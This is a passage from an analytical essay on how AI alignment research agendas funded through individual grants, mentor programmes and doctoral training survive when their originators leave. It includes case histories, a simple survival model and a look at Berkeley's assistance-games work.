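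Sometimes a company takes over the work. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) had paid several independent researchers to study sparse autoencoders, a technique for picking out the concepts that an AI model uses internally. One manager believed that Anthropic had later hired some of them to continue (LTFF, 2024). This is good for the agenda, but we can't tell from it whether the agenda would have survived without those researchers, because they were still the ones working on it.

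In principle, a funder could keep an agenda going by remembering why it mattered and finding someone else to pursue it. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was badly placed to do this because it also depended on particular people. When it closed, its outgoing lead said that its record mostly reflected the judgement of certain individuals, and that a new team shouldn't inherit a reputation it hadn't earned. EA Funds also described the fund's identity as closely tied to the people running it. The managers passed live applications to other funders if the applicants had agreed, but the understanding behind past decisions is harder to transfer.

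### A simple model of survival

A little arithmetic can show how much trained people might help. Suppose that an agenda's leader leaves in any given year with probability *h*. The leader has *k* trained people, and each of them would continue the agenda with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that none of them continues is (1 − p)^k, so the agenda survives a departure with probability

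s = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The agenda ends in a given year only if the leader leaves and nobody continues, which has probability h(1 − s). If each new leader again has *k* trained people, the agenda's chance of lasting five years is

(1 − h(1 − s))^5

The table gives three results for *h* = 0.2, a one in five chance that the leader leaves each year.

| Arrangement | k | p | Chance of surviving a departure | Chance of lasting five years |
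|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone researcher | 0 | none | 0 | 0.33 |
| Three students who often continue | 3 | 0.3 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Three students who rarely continue | 3 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.39 |

These numbers are illustrative and don't come from real agendas, but they show that students protect an agenda only if they stay with it. Three students who each have a 30% chance of continuing more than double the lone researcher's chance of 0.33, while three who each have a 5% chance barely change it. A leader would need 21 students with a 5% chance to get as much protection as three with a 30% chance. How often students stay with their supervisor's topic therefore matters at least as much as how many students a grant can pay for.

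The same formula applies to strangers. If 21 forum readers each had a 5% chance of taking over a lone researcher's agenda, they would protect it as well as the three committed students would. This is the best argument for publishing on forums, although most readers of a technical post probably have a much lower chance.

The model's assumptions mostly favor the group. Students' choices aren't independent, since a funding cut or a wave of hiring by AI companies could lead them all to leave at once. A successor may also have no trained replacement. If the first leader has three students who each continue with probability 0.3, but every later leader works alone, the chance of lasting five years falls from 0.70 to 0.60.

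The table also uses the same departure rate for everyone, although a researcher who has to find new money every six months may well leave sooner than a professor with a permanent job. A lone researcher with a 10% chance of leaving each year would have a 0.59 chance of keeping the agenda going for five years, compared with 0.39 for a leader with three students who rarely continue. Longer grants to individuals could therefore make agendas last longer even if nobody else were trained, but those agendas would still end when the person left.

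## Four agendas paid for by grants to individuals

How long an agenda lasts depends largely on who besides its leader would carry it on. John Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy, Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes all developed alignment agendas while living at least partly on grants, and their histories give some idea of who those other people were and who paid them. These four cases can't show how common any pattern is, because they were chosen for being well documented. Grant managers wrote at length about researchers they admired, while most people who gave up after a stipend or two left little record. Richard Möhn did write about giving up, and his case is a useful contrast.

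### John Wentworth and natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that many things in the world can be described well by a small summary, and that very different minds, including AI systems, will learn the same summaries. For example, temperature and pressure are enough to predict almost everything the air in a room will do to somebody standing in it, without tracking every molecule. If he is right, a trained model probably contains many of the concepts that people use, in a form that researchers could find and work with. Otherwise, an AI system could be highly competent while using concepts that nobody can translate.

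Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell later gave the idea a mathematical form, the natural latent. Suppose somebody tosses a coin of unknown bias 2,000 times, then gives the first 1,000 results to one person and the rest to another. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing more about one half of the results from seeing the other. Each person can also estimate the bias quite accurately from their half alone. A quantity with both properties is a natural latent.

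Any other quantity that makes the two halves independent must contain the same information. If each half determines the bias exactly, then the bias equals both f(first half) and g(second half). Given the other quantity, the halves are independent, so f and g are too. But f and g are equal, and a variable can be independent of itself only if it is constant. The other quantity therefore determines the bias. This is why two minds that organise the world differently might still share some concepts. Real data meet the conditions only approximately, so much of the technical work is about how much error the result can tolerate.

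The LTFF gave Wentworth $35,000 in 2021 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), four of its six managers gave his application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, who wrote up the grant, found the project very exciting but would have supported Wentworth even if he hadn't. He thought researchers who had done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so they felt free to pursue ideas that others doubted. At the fund's typical cost for a year of work, $35,000 would pay for only about four months.

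Bergal and colleagues list the next grant as $180,000 in September 2022 for a year's research on applications of natural abstraction. An unofficial list of grants adds $30,000 in 2019 and $200,000 in 2023, which would bring the LTFF's total support to $445,000.

By 2025, Wentworth had money from elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $258,000 for research led by him and a separate $230,000 for research led by Lorell. Lightcone Infrastructure, the charity that runs LessWrong, hosted both grants. Its head, Oliver Habryka, was also the LTFF manager who assessed Kosoy's and Turner's applications.

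Lorell is the main reason to think that this agenda could outlast its originator. He helped develop natural latents and had a grant nearly as large as Wentworth's. But joint work can't show whether he sets his own research problems, as someone continuing the agenda would. The phrase "research led by" can't show this either, because the fund also used it for another individual grantee. Lorell and Wentworth also shared a funder and a host organisation, so a single bad funding round could have stopped them both.

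Other people worked on a related part of Wentworth's programme, which asks what structures evolution or training tends to produce. In May 2022, Lucius Bushnaq, Callum McDougall and Avery Griffin received $125,000 from the LTFF to study why neural networks develop separate modules. Bushnaq received another $72,560 the following January, for two people, and David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi shared $26,342 for six months on the same subject. These grants total about $224,000, slightly more than the $215,000 confirmed in the fund's reports for Wentworth himself. The LTFF therefore paid several people to work on his ideas, but modularity is a different problem from natural abstraction, and someone who studies it isn't necessarily able to continue the main agenda.

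The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of 2026 grants doesn't include Wentworth or Lorell. This isn't good evidence that the work stopped, because the list may be incomplete, and either man could have been living on the 2025 grant or on money from another funder.

### Vanessa Kosoy and the learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy wants a mathematical theory of agents that learn, so that researchers could prove a design safe before anyone built it. Theories of learning often assume that the truth is one of the hypotheses the learner is considering. No real agent can meet this condition, because the world is far more complicated than anything the agent could hold in its memory. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel from 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe part of the world and leave the rest open. A hypothesis of this kind is a set of probability distributions, and the agent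 chooses the policy with the best expected result under the least favourable distribution in the set. If H is the set, μ a distribution in it, π a policy and U the agent's utility, the agent chooses

π to maximise min over μ in H of E[U | π, μ]

Suppose the agent knows only that a coin's probability of landing heads is between 0.4 and 0.7. A bet that pays $10 on heads has an expected value of $4 in the worst case, so the agent would rather have $5 for sure. An agent that used the middle value of 0.55 would value the bet at $5.50 and choose it over the $5. This caution lets Kosoy prove guarantees that hold even though the agent's picture of the world is incomplete.

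The LTFF gave her $100,000 in late 2020. In the fund's *November 2020* report (2020), Habryka called this the grant he was most excited about in that round, although he hadn't had the chance to understand her agenda fully. He relied on strongly positive references from MIRI, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and several independent researchers. Almost all of them thought her agenda was worth pursuing, though not all would have called it the single most promising direction in the field. He had also benefited from reading some of her other research, and admired her reviews of other people's work.

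A second grant of $100,000 followed in April 2023. It covered half of Kosoy's stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, so her full stipend totaled about $100,000 a year. This was much more secure than a series of six-month stipends, and it gave an established institute a stake in her work.

Habryka still hadn't engaged much with the central agenda. He wrote in the report by Bergal and colleagues that he hadn't found anyone else who could explain it to him fairly simply, though he had heard that a podcast interview with Kosoy was a better introduction than earlier material. This may be the most direct sign of dependence on one person in any of the four histories, though Appel could presumably have explained the work, and Habryka may not have looked very hard. The people who wrote references also knew enough about the work to recommend it. But it is much easier to see that a theory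 is promising than to extend it, and a newcomer who can't get a simple explanation has to spend a lot of time before finding out whether there is anything for them to do.

In July 2022 the LTFF gave a newcomer, Viktoria Malyasova, $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism before she started a mentor programme. The grant was enough for a few weeks of preparation but not for research.

Kosoy later led a small group at the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, an Israeli non-profit. The agenda then seems to have moved to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL), for which the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $140,000 in 2025. The fund's announcement doesn't name any researchers at CORAL, so Kosoy's connection with it is likely but not certain. If she is connected with it, hers is the only one of the four agendas to have gained its own organisation. An organisation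 can hire people and might appoint a new leader, but $140,000 would have paid one researcher for only about 17 months at Kosoy's 2023 stipend. CORAL is also missing from the fund's 2026 list, though its absence should be read with the same caution as Wentworth's.

### Alex Turner and shard theory

Shard theory is an account of how training on rewards produces values. When a child drinks some juice and enjoys it, the reward strengthens the thoughts and actions that came just before. This creates a "shard", an influence on the child's decisions that becomes active when juice might be nearby. The child doesn't necessarily come to want the reward signal itself. On this view, an adult's values are a large collection of shards that formed in different situations and sometimes conflict. If AI systems learn in a similar way, a model that got high scores in training won't necessarily value high scores,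 and researchers need to find out which sequences of rewards produce which values. Turner set out the theory in 2022 with Quintin Pope, a doctoral student.

Turner had been receiving grants for years by then. The Long-Term Future Fund gave him $30,000 in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021, all during his doctorate. The 2019 grant was for a thesis on AI systems that accept correction and don't pursue their goals to extremes. The 2020 grant was for work on when AI systems would seek power, and the 2021 grant was for work on how to define and avoid unwanted side effects. None of this work was on shard theory, which Turner thought of later, so the $90,000 paid for his training.

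Bergal and colleagues list three more grants. The first was $31,500 in 2022 to top up Turner's pay during a year's fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, so shard theory came from someone with a university post as well as an individual grant. In March 2023, Turner and four others received $115,411 for experiments on changing a network's motivations from the inside, which led to work on activation steering. The fund then approved $220,000 for Turner to spend a year on shard theory and on how trained networks make decisions, but hadn't paid it when their report came out.

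Habryka, who wrote up these grants, doubted that Turner's work on side effects would solve the central problems of alignment, and would probably not have recommended the 2019 grant if other researchers hadn't been keen. He didn't find shard theory very exciting either. But he thought Turner kept getting more out of unpromising ideas than anyone could have expected, and counted the grants to him among the fund's best of recent years.

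In 2020 Habryka argued more generally that it was usually better to fund a promising approach that many people doubted than one that everybody already considered good, because somebody else would probably pursue the popular one anyway. This is a sensible way to get neglected work done. It also means that the LTFF preferred agendas that few other people were likely to take over, so an agenda could already depend on one person before the LTFF paid for any of it.

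Unlike Kosoy's work, Turner's was fairly easy for outsiders to follow. Habryka praised the effort Turner put into a series of introductory posts, and thought most researchers neglected this kind of work. He was less happy with the formal, academic presentation of Turner's power-seeking results, which had led people to read too much into them, and he believed Turner regretted it too.

Shard theory soon attracted other grant recipients. In September 2022, Logan Smith received $40,000 for six months' work on how reward schedules form inner values. A month later, David Udell received $100,000 for a year of conceptual research and explanatory writing with Team Shard, the group that had formed around Turner. At least four people were therefore working on the theory within months of its publication, more than many doctoral supervisors could assign to a new idea so quickly. But their commitment may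 not have been very deep. Smith had received another $40,000 from the LTFF in January 2022 to build language-model tools for alignment researchers, so shard theory was his second subject in nine months.

Turner later joined Google DeepMind. Most of the research he has published since then is about controlling what models learn and how they behave, and little of it mentions shard theory by name. Nobody else seems to have continued the theory as a separate agenda. Research on how training shapes a model's goals still addresses some of its questions, but most of the people doing that work would probably be doing it even if Turner had never written about shards.

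### Steven Byrnes and brain-like AI

Byrnes, a physicist by training, asks what would happen if somebody built an AI system that learned the way the human brain does. He divides the brain into two parts. One, which includes the cortex, starts with almost no knowledge and learns throughout life. The other, which includes the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains built-in drives and sends the learning part signals about what is good or bad. Engineers might copy the learning part without knowing which drives to put in the other, and the result could be a highly capable system with no concern for anybody. Byrnes therefore tries to work out which drives produce kindness, guilt and the desire for approval in people, in case a version of them would work in a machine.

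He began this work in his spare time and went full-time in 2021 with a grant from a donor lottery, in which many people pay into a pot and the winner decides which causes receive all of it. The winner was Beth Barnes, an alignment researcher. Because she made the decision as an individual, there was no fund that might have revisited it a few years later. The LTFF wrote public reports on its grants to Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner, but this grant had no such report, and its size is harder to establish.

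In 2022, Byrnes took a salaried job at the Astera Institute, a Californian non-profit founded by the software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb. He kept the same agenda and was still publishing on it in 2025. The grant was therefore the kind of bridge to employment that the LTFF's Adam Gleave had in mind, and the agenda survived because the new employer let Byrnes continue it.

A salary removes the need to apply for money every few months and probably makes a researcher less likely to leave the field, but it doesn't by itself train a successor. Astera could in principle replace Byrnes, as a university could, but an institute that hired him because it liked his ideas might not want to find someone else with similar ones.

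The clearest sign that anyone else has taken up the agenda is a small grant from the LTFF. In September 2022, it gave Gunnar Zarncke $16,600 for a one-year project to reverse-engineer human social instincts by putting Byrnes's ideas into practice. The project was an attempt to develop the work rather than just comment on it. But the grant came to less than $1,400 a month, which is too little to live on in most places where alignment researchers work, so it can have paid for only part of one person's time.

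### Richard Möhn, who left

Möhn spent four years trying to become an alignment researcher. In *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), which he wrote under the name rmoehn, he describes being a research student in Kagoshima, Japan, then programming part-time, then receiving nine months of funding between January 2019 and January 2020. The money came through Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. Möhn decided he needed $5,000 a month, which would total about $45,000.

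Möhn didn't have an agenda of his own. Much of his work was on Christiano's, which aimed to build trustworthy AI systems by having people break hard questions into easier ones with the help of weaker systems. He wrote a program that implemented a version of this idea, drew up 23 possible research projects, and began experiments on what happens when the human overseer makes mistakes. He might therefore have become someone who could continue another person's agenda.

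When the funding ended, he applied to the LTFF and to a fund run by the Effective Altruism Foundation, and both turned him down. For family reasons he didn't want to leave Japan, and he knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him to work remotely. AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, had chosen his proposal for one of its teams in Toronto, but he couldn't find the money to support himself while he took part. In March 2020 he announced that he was going back to software.

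Möhn didn't blame his funders. He thought his results hadn't been good enough to persuade Christiano to carry on, and he hadn't got to know the people who might have vouched for him. He believed his biggest mistake was trying to produce results from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 learning the basics of machine learning. Later he added that he had moved between areas too often, so that each project started from nothing. He also disliked the constant doubt about whether his research was useful, and found writing software more satisfying because he could tell whether it worked.

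Möhn's post shows how much harder it was to get money without a reputation, though it is only one person's view of his own failure, and better funding might not have changed the outcome. Hubinger was prepared to support Wentworth even if he didn't find the project exciting, and Habryka funded research by Turner that he expected to be fruitless. Möhn had nobody who would do that for him. Someone who starts an agenda can get grants because of their earlier ideas, while a person who might continue it has to prove themselves on a short grant, working on problems for which somebody else will probably get most of the credit.

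### How the agendas compare

Individual grants seem to have a bigger weakness than paying for only one researcher. Of the four agendas, shard theory was the least exposed to that problem, but it seems to have faded the most. In 2022 and early 2023, the LTFF gave Smith and Udell $140,000 between them, on top of the $115,411 for Turner's team. In the same period it gave $4,400 for somebody to learn infra-Bayesianism and $16,600 for a project based on Byrnes's ideas. These sums could be too low, since 52 of the fund's grantees asked not to appear in public reports, but the difference is large. Kosoy's and Byrnes's agendas lasted longer with fewer paid helpers, apparently because Kosoy and Byrnes themselves stayed.

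There are other possible explanations. Smith and Udell joined when the theory was new, with funding for a year at most, and may never have been in a position to lead it. Turner may also have decided that the theory had served its purpose, in which case little was lost when he turned to other problems. We can't tell from the other three agendas which explanation is right, because Wentworth, Kosoy and Byrnes were all still working on theirs in 2025.

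In all three agendas with a prominent second researcher, that person (Lorell, Appel or Pope) worked with the originator as a colleague and didn't need to be paid from the originator's stipend. Such collaboration is an advantage of a field in which people publish early and argue in public, but it depends on the right person happening to come along, whereas a principal investigator with a five-year grant can advertise for one.

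The amounts in the table are those that appear in the funders' own records, except where it says otherwise.

| Agenda | Money for the originator | Who else worked on it | Continued without the originator? | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wentworth: minds share natural concepts | LTFF, $35,000 (2021) and $180,000 for a year (2022); Survival and Flourishing Fund, $258,000 (2025); unofficial list adds $230,000 | Lorell, with $230,000 of his own in 2025; several people on modularity | Untested; Lorell is the likeliest continuer | Unclear; no entry for either man in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 list |
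| Kosoy: a mathematical theory of safe learning agents | LTFF, $100,000 (2020) and $100,000 over two years (2023), with MIRI matching the second | Appel; a small group, probably now CORAL | Untested | Unclear; no entry for CORAL in the same list |
| Turner: rewards form values piece by piece | LTFF, $121,500 (2019 to 2022), mostly for earlier work; $220,000 approved in 2023; $115,411 for a team of five | Pope, Smith, Udell and others | Apparently not as a separate agenda | Apparently dormant under its own name |
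| Byrnes: safe drives for brain-like AI | Donor lottery grant (2021), amount unclear; salary from Astera since 2022 | Zarncke, with $16,600 | Untested | Unclear; Byrnes was still publishing on it in 2025 |
| Möhn: experiments on Christiano's ideas | Nine months through Christiano (2019), about $45,000 at his stated rate | Christiano, whose agenda it was | Not applicable, since Möhn wasn't the originator | Möhn left the field in 2020 |

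## Who learns to carry the work on

None of the four originators led a university group, so none had doctoral students who might take over. A professor usually has several, but whether they keep the agenda going depends on how well they learn to choose its problems and whether they want to continue working on it after they graduate.

### Doctoral training

In the sciences, the grant that pays a doctoral student is usually for particular problems, so the thesis tends to fall within the group's agenda. A new student takes some courses and starts on a small problem that the supervisor expects to work out, such as an extension of an older student's paper. The older student explains the code and whatever nobody wrote down, because the supervisor is often busy teaching or applying for money. In later years, more of the ideas come from the student. By the time students write their theses, many have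 taught a newcomer.

*Should Young Computer Scientists Stop Collaborating with their Doctoral Advisors?* (Rosenfeld and Maksimov, 2022) found that the median doctorate in its sample lasted four years and that the median student published a first paper after one year. Students averaged about four papers by graduation, and between 31% and 51% of those papers, depending on the type of student, didn't include the supervisor as an author. Many students therefore had some practice working without their supervisor before they left, although a paper that doesn't name the supervisor may still follow the supervisor's plan.

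A group that takes one new student a year for a four-year doctorate has four students at any time. When the most senior student leaves, the other three have spent one, two and three years on the work. A lone researcher on a six-month stipend can't reproduce this overlap.

### When students graduate

Keeping up the overlap takes effort. Before a 2019 workshop for people who ran American research software projects, the organisers asked them what they did when students graduated or senior staff left. *Future Directions of the Cyberinfrastructure for Sustained Scientific Innovation (CSSI) Program* (Arora, Li and colleagues, 2020) includes their answers.

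The most confident leader always paired one master's student with two undergraduates. The master's student left after a year, by which time the undergraduates knew the project and could either continue or make way for new recruits. This leader had never had a project fall through. Another group put two people on every part of its project and had anyone leaving hand over their work in a series of presentations. Several others tried to find each student's replacement early enough for the two to work side by side.

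For many leaders, this didn't work reliably. One called it "a hit and miss strategy". Another said that software was sometimes neglected for years after people left, and a third, who tried to keep a pipeline of students, sometimes spent weekends writing the code alone. Hiring was also slow. One leader couldn't advertise a job until the grant to pay for it arrived, and by then the first deadlines were close. Some thought relying on students at all was a mistake, because a student's priority is to graduate. One would have preferred one good senior employee to four graduate students, but universities struggle to pay for such people between grants.

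People at the workshop agreed that large groups could easily cope with losing someone. They also recommended that principal investigators be able to finish a project alone if necessary, which assumes they are still there. Nearly all the answers describe how a leader replaces other people, and only one mentions that good leaders plan to make themselves replaceable, though the organisers hadn't asked about this directly. A group can cope well with losing students and still depend on its leader, like the hypothetical group in which Dana chose every problem.

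### Mentor programmes

Independent researchers can't award doctorates, so mentor programmes developed around them. An organisation finds newcomers, may pay them, and matches them with researchers, who need only supply a project and some of their time. A researcher living on a stipend can therefore supervise somebody without hiring them. Wentworth, Kosoy and Turner have all mentored at MATS.

MATS is the best known of these programmes. Its first full cohort had 31 fellows and 7 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). Four years later there were 120 fellows and 100 mentors (MATS, *Summer 2026*), so the number of fellows per mentor fell from more than four to just over one. Many more agendas now get a newcomer each summer, but the typical mentor has fewer potential successors, particularly as some mentors share their fellows. MATS has partly made up for this by moving to three cohorts a year.

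The winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks, and MATS pays fellows $6,400 a month plus housing and meals. For the following summer, MATS offers a $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for compute. Money is much less of an obstacle for these fellows than it was for Möhn, at least until the programme ends.

Each stream at MATS has one or more mentors with a shared agenda. Applicants rank the streams they want to join, mentors rank the applicants, and MATS uses both rankings to decide on offers. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending 22 hours on an unsuccessful application, 13 of them on questions for particular streams, and estimates, partly from hearsay, that the acceptance rate is roughly 5 to 8%. A mentor with a popular agenda can probably choose among many people who have already spent hours thinking about it.

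Other programmes are easier to join. SPAR listed 137 projects for spring 2026. It accepts undergraduates and doesn't require research experience, according to its *Research program for AI risks*. AI Safety Camp, which chose one of Möhn's proposals, lets people with a project recruit a small team. A commenter on *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised* describes both as unpaid and less competitive, and expects many people to go through them before reapplying to the paid programmes. Fellows at Pivotal, a full-time programme in London, have ranged from an 18-year-old undergraduate to a software engineer with 20 years of experience, according to its *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London*.

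| Programme | Length | Pay | How newcomers find a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks from 2027; some fellows stay six months or more longer | $6,400 a month, plus housing and meals | Mentors and applicants rank each other |
| Pivotal | At least 9 weeks | Stipend | Applicants choose from a list of mentors |
| SPAR | About three months, part-time and remote | Unpaid | Applicants choose from a list of projects |
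| AI Safety Camp | About three months, part-time and online | Unpaid | Applicants join a team whose leader proposed the project |

MATS reports that 75% of those who took part before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Christopher Clay looked up the profiles of 647 people from nine programmes for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 11% had gone on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of the 218 from MATS. The final shares will probably be higher, because Clay included people still on their first programme. He thought a rate above 10% didn't seem very efficient. A second fellowship could still help an agenda if the fellow used it to continue the same work.

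Neither set of figures measures how often that happens. If someone studies infra-Bayesianism for 12 weeks and then takes a job testing chatbots, MATS reasonably counts that as a success, since its purpose is to bring people into the field, but Kosoy's agenda loses that person. The most useful figure for continuity would be the share of fellows still setting problems in their mentor's agenda two years later, and no programme seems to publish it.

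### Which agendas get newcomers

Programmes can't produce successors for an agenda that nobody offers to teach. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects and mentor streams that MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp had published, and labelled each with its research themes. Garg treats every project as a bet on where the field will need its next researchers. These projects are a better guide to the future than a count of papers, which mostly reflects what people chose to work on a year or two earlier.

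But a list of projects leaves out researchers who work alone and don't mentor, and their agendas could be the ones with no successor. It also counts a stream with a hundred applicants the same as one with three. And even if a theme is popular, a particular agenda within it may have nobody to continue it. Thirty projects on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI models, might belong to thirty mentors with different ideas about what to look for.

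Theoretical agendas seem to be at a disadvantage. *Roadmap through AI safety programs for early-career technical researchers* estimates that more than 80% of full-time AI safety researchers, and most fellowship teams, do empirical work, mostly hands-on experiments with language models. Theory is only one of seven tracks at MATS. In 2024, Ryan Kidd, who helps to run MATS, wrote in *Why I funded PIBBSS* that about half of MATS's technical research was basic. He counted interpretability and model testing as basic research, along with agent foundations (the mathematical study of agents, which includes Wentworth's and Kosoy's work), so theory's share was presumably much smaller.

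This could be a sensible response to demand. Empirical projects suit a short programme because a fellow can test an idea within weeks. Someone who joins Kosoy's agenda may need most of the 12 weeks to learn the mathematics.

### Whether a few months is enough

Kidd didn't think MATS was a good place to train people who start new lines of research, although a few had come through it. He thought they would ideally need 12 to 24 months, but the programme then lasted ten weeks, with an optional four-month extension. MATS chose people to suit established mentors' preferences rather than for their own research ideas. Its teaching focused more on scientific and engineering skills than on coming up with ideas or noticing what a field was missing.

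Kidd was writing about people who start agendas, and continuing one is easier. The reasons for the agenda already exist, along with a list of problems and a person who can answer questions. Choosing fellows to fit their mentors' preferences is a drawback for anyone who wants new agendas, but it should help an existing one, because the people who arrive already like it. Someone continuing an agenda still has to come up with new problems, however, and Kidd thought this was the skill the programme taught least.

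The other difficulty is that fellows have little time. A fellow who completes 12 weeks and a six-month extension has spent about nine months on the work, less than the year that the median doctoral student in Rosenfeld and Maksimov's sample needed to publish a first paper. Doctoral students also take courses, so the comparison is a little unfair to them. Even a year may not be enough, since Udell had that long for shard theory and doesn't seem to have carried it on.

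Fellows with a lot of experience might manage it much faster. PIBBSS (now Principles of Intelligence) recruits established academics from other subjects, such as physics and law, and Kidd praised its record of helping them apply their existing skills to AI safety. One of them, Adam Shai, developed an approach to interpretability that draws on computational mechanics, a branch of physics. Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS, called this a great example of what it could do, but noted that the ideas were already fairly mature when they reached PIBBSS. But experienced people may prefer to bring a new agenda, as Shai did.

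Apollo Research, the best-known success of MATS, is a similar case. Marius Hobbhahn, a former fellow, says it almost certainly wouldn't have existed without the programme. An organisation with its own staff is probably worth more to the field than one more person working on a mentor's problems, but this example suggests that the most capable fellows often leave to start something of their own.

A mentorship programme lasting a few months can introduce a fellow to an agenda and let the mentor judge their ability, but it will rarely be enough to prepare a beginner to continue the work. Whether the fellow can stay on the topic afterwards matters more. If a grant or job lets them do so for another year or two, the programme has served as the first stage of a longer apprenticeship. Otherwise, the mentor has to start again with the next cohort.

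### Whether students stay with the topic

A doctorate lasts long enough to train a successor, but graduates have good reasons to work on something else. When Ariel Rosenfeld started a permanent-track job at an Israeli university, he published a few more papers with his doctoral supervisor, mostly left over from his thesis. His head of department reprimanded him and claimed that this could harm his career. Rosenfeld was surprised and could find no research that supported the claim, so he and Oleg Maksimov studied the question themselves.

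Rosenfeld and Maksimov combined a database of computer science papers with a record of who had supervised whom to get about 14,000 pairs of supervisors and students. Of the students, 3,401 had published for at least five years after graduating and 993 for at least ten. For each year after graduation, they calculated the share of a person's papers co-written with the former supervisor. A clustering program then sorted people into three groups by how this share changed over time. One group stopped working with their supervisors almost at once, another tapered off over about five years, and a third kept collaborating. Andrew Ng, a pioneer of machine learning, is in the first group and published nothing with his supervisor after graduating. Zhu Han of the University of Houston is in the third and has written almost 50 papers with his.

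The table gives the size of each group and its average success. A researcher with an h-index of 24 has written 24 papers with at least 24 citations each.

| Worked with supervisor after graduating | Share at 5 years | Share at 10 years | h-index at 5 years | h-index at 10 years | Citations at 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped almost at once | 57.3% | 60.3% | 24 | 38 | 4,520 |
| Tapered off over about five years | 34.0% | 36.7% | 22 | 36 | 3,682 |
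| Carried on | 8.7% | 3.0% | 20 | 32 | 2,541 |

The people who stopped at once did significantly better than the other two groups on h-index and total citations at both points. The difference between tapering off and carrying on was not statistically significant, and only 30 people were still in the third group after ten years. People who carried on also had careers about 10% shorter. Rosenfeld and Maksimov concluded that young computer scientists should stop working with their supervisors as soon as possible.

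This advice implies that a professor who hopes former students will keep an agenda going is asking them to do something that may hurt their careers. Hiring committees want evidence that a candidate can do original work, which is harder to provide while still solving a supervisor's problems. Rosenfeld and Maksimov also cite research from other fields finding that people who moved away from their supervisor's topic tended to have more scientific impact. An independent researcher's collaborators may face less of this pressure, since they won't be up for tenure.

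The evidence doesn't fully support the advice. Stronger researchers may find it easier to work alone, in which case leaving the supervisor didn't cause their success. Rosenfeld and Maksimov reply that the first two groups were probably similarly promising, because their supervisors were similarly successful. But those who stopped at once had already written 51% of their doctoral papers without the supervisor, compared with 39% for those who tapered off, so the groups differed before they graduated. The sample also leaves out everyone who stopped publishing within five years, and these people can't have continued their supervisors' agendas in print.

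For continuity, a more important problem is that writing papers with a supervisor isn't the same as working on the supervisor's topic. A graduate who pursues the old agenda at a new university, without the supervisor's name on the papers, is a continuer, but Rosenfeld and Maksimov would count that person as highly independent, along with somebody who had switched to an unrelated subject. A graduate who still writes every paper with the supervisor may be more like Eli, who worked on the problems that Dana gave him. The 8.7% who carried on therefore can't be used as the chance of a student continuing in the survival model. Estimating that chance would require comparing topics as well as authors, as van den Besselaar and Sandström did for four researchers.

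Another result suggests that a leader's fame can make an agenda look safer than it is. The supervisors of graduates who carried on their topic had h-indexes 9 to 10% higher than the supervisors of those who didn't. Rosenfeld and Maksimov speculate that graduates may hope to become the next star of a famous supervisor's topic, or may still want access to the supervisor's money and contacts. Both incentives would soon fade if the supervisor left.

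### Assistance games at Berkeley

The Center for Human-Compatible AI is a good place to look for these patterns in alignment research because it trains doctoral students and has its own research agenda. The agenda's central idea is the assistance game, in which a person and a machine want the same outcome, but only the person knows what it is, so the machine has to work it out from what the person does. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student, introduced the idea in 2016 with three Berkeley professors, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell.

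A year later, the same four used a simple version to ask when a machine would let somebody switch it off. Suppose the machine is considering an action whose value to the person is U, and isn't sure what U is. It can act, which is worth U, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can wait and let the person decide. A person who knows U will allow the action only if U is positive, so the expected value of waiting is E[max(U, 0)], and

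E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the better of the other two options. If there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10, acting has an expected value of 2, switching off has a value of 0, and waiting has an expected value of 6. The machine gains by leaving the decision to the person because the machine is uncertain of U, the action's value. The gain disappears if the machine becomes sure of U, and waiting can be the worse choice if the person often makes mistakes. Both conditions leave students many problems to work on.

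Of the Center's best-known graduates, Hadfield-Menell stayed closest to the topic. He became a professor at MIT, where he can train his own students, but his group also works on many other problems, such as testing and interpreting language models. Rohin Shah led a 2020 paper on the advantages of assistance games over methods that first learn what people want and then act on it. He then joined DeepMind, where he has worked on a wide range of safety problems. Adam Gleave, who was also one of the LTFF's managers, worked mostly on other subjects even as a student, including attacks that make game-playing systems fail. He later co-founded FAR AI, a non-profit research organisation.

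All three stayed in alignment research, which is a success for the Center, but none seems to have made assistance games their main subject. They aren't a representative sample, and less prominent graduates may have stayed closer to the topic.

The work continued at Berkeley anyway because new students took it up. In 2025, the doctoral student Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant for the video game Minecraft that had to work out what a person was trying to build and help with it. Minecraft is far more complicated than the small examples in the early papers. Nine years after the agenda began, it still had new problems and new people to solve them, which is a better record than shard theory's.

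But Russell and Dragan were among Laidlaw's co-authors. Some of the professors had stayed the same while the students changed, as in the software projects whose leaders kept training replacements. That may not last much longer, because Dragan has joined Google DeepMind and Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme now lists Russell as an emeritus professor. Emeritus professors often keep doing research, but they usually take on fewer new students. The future of assistance games may depend on whether Hadfield-Menell, Laidlaw or somebody else Russell and Dragan trained wants to give these problems to their own students.

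## What happens when the researcher leaves or the money stops

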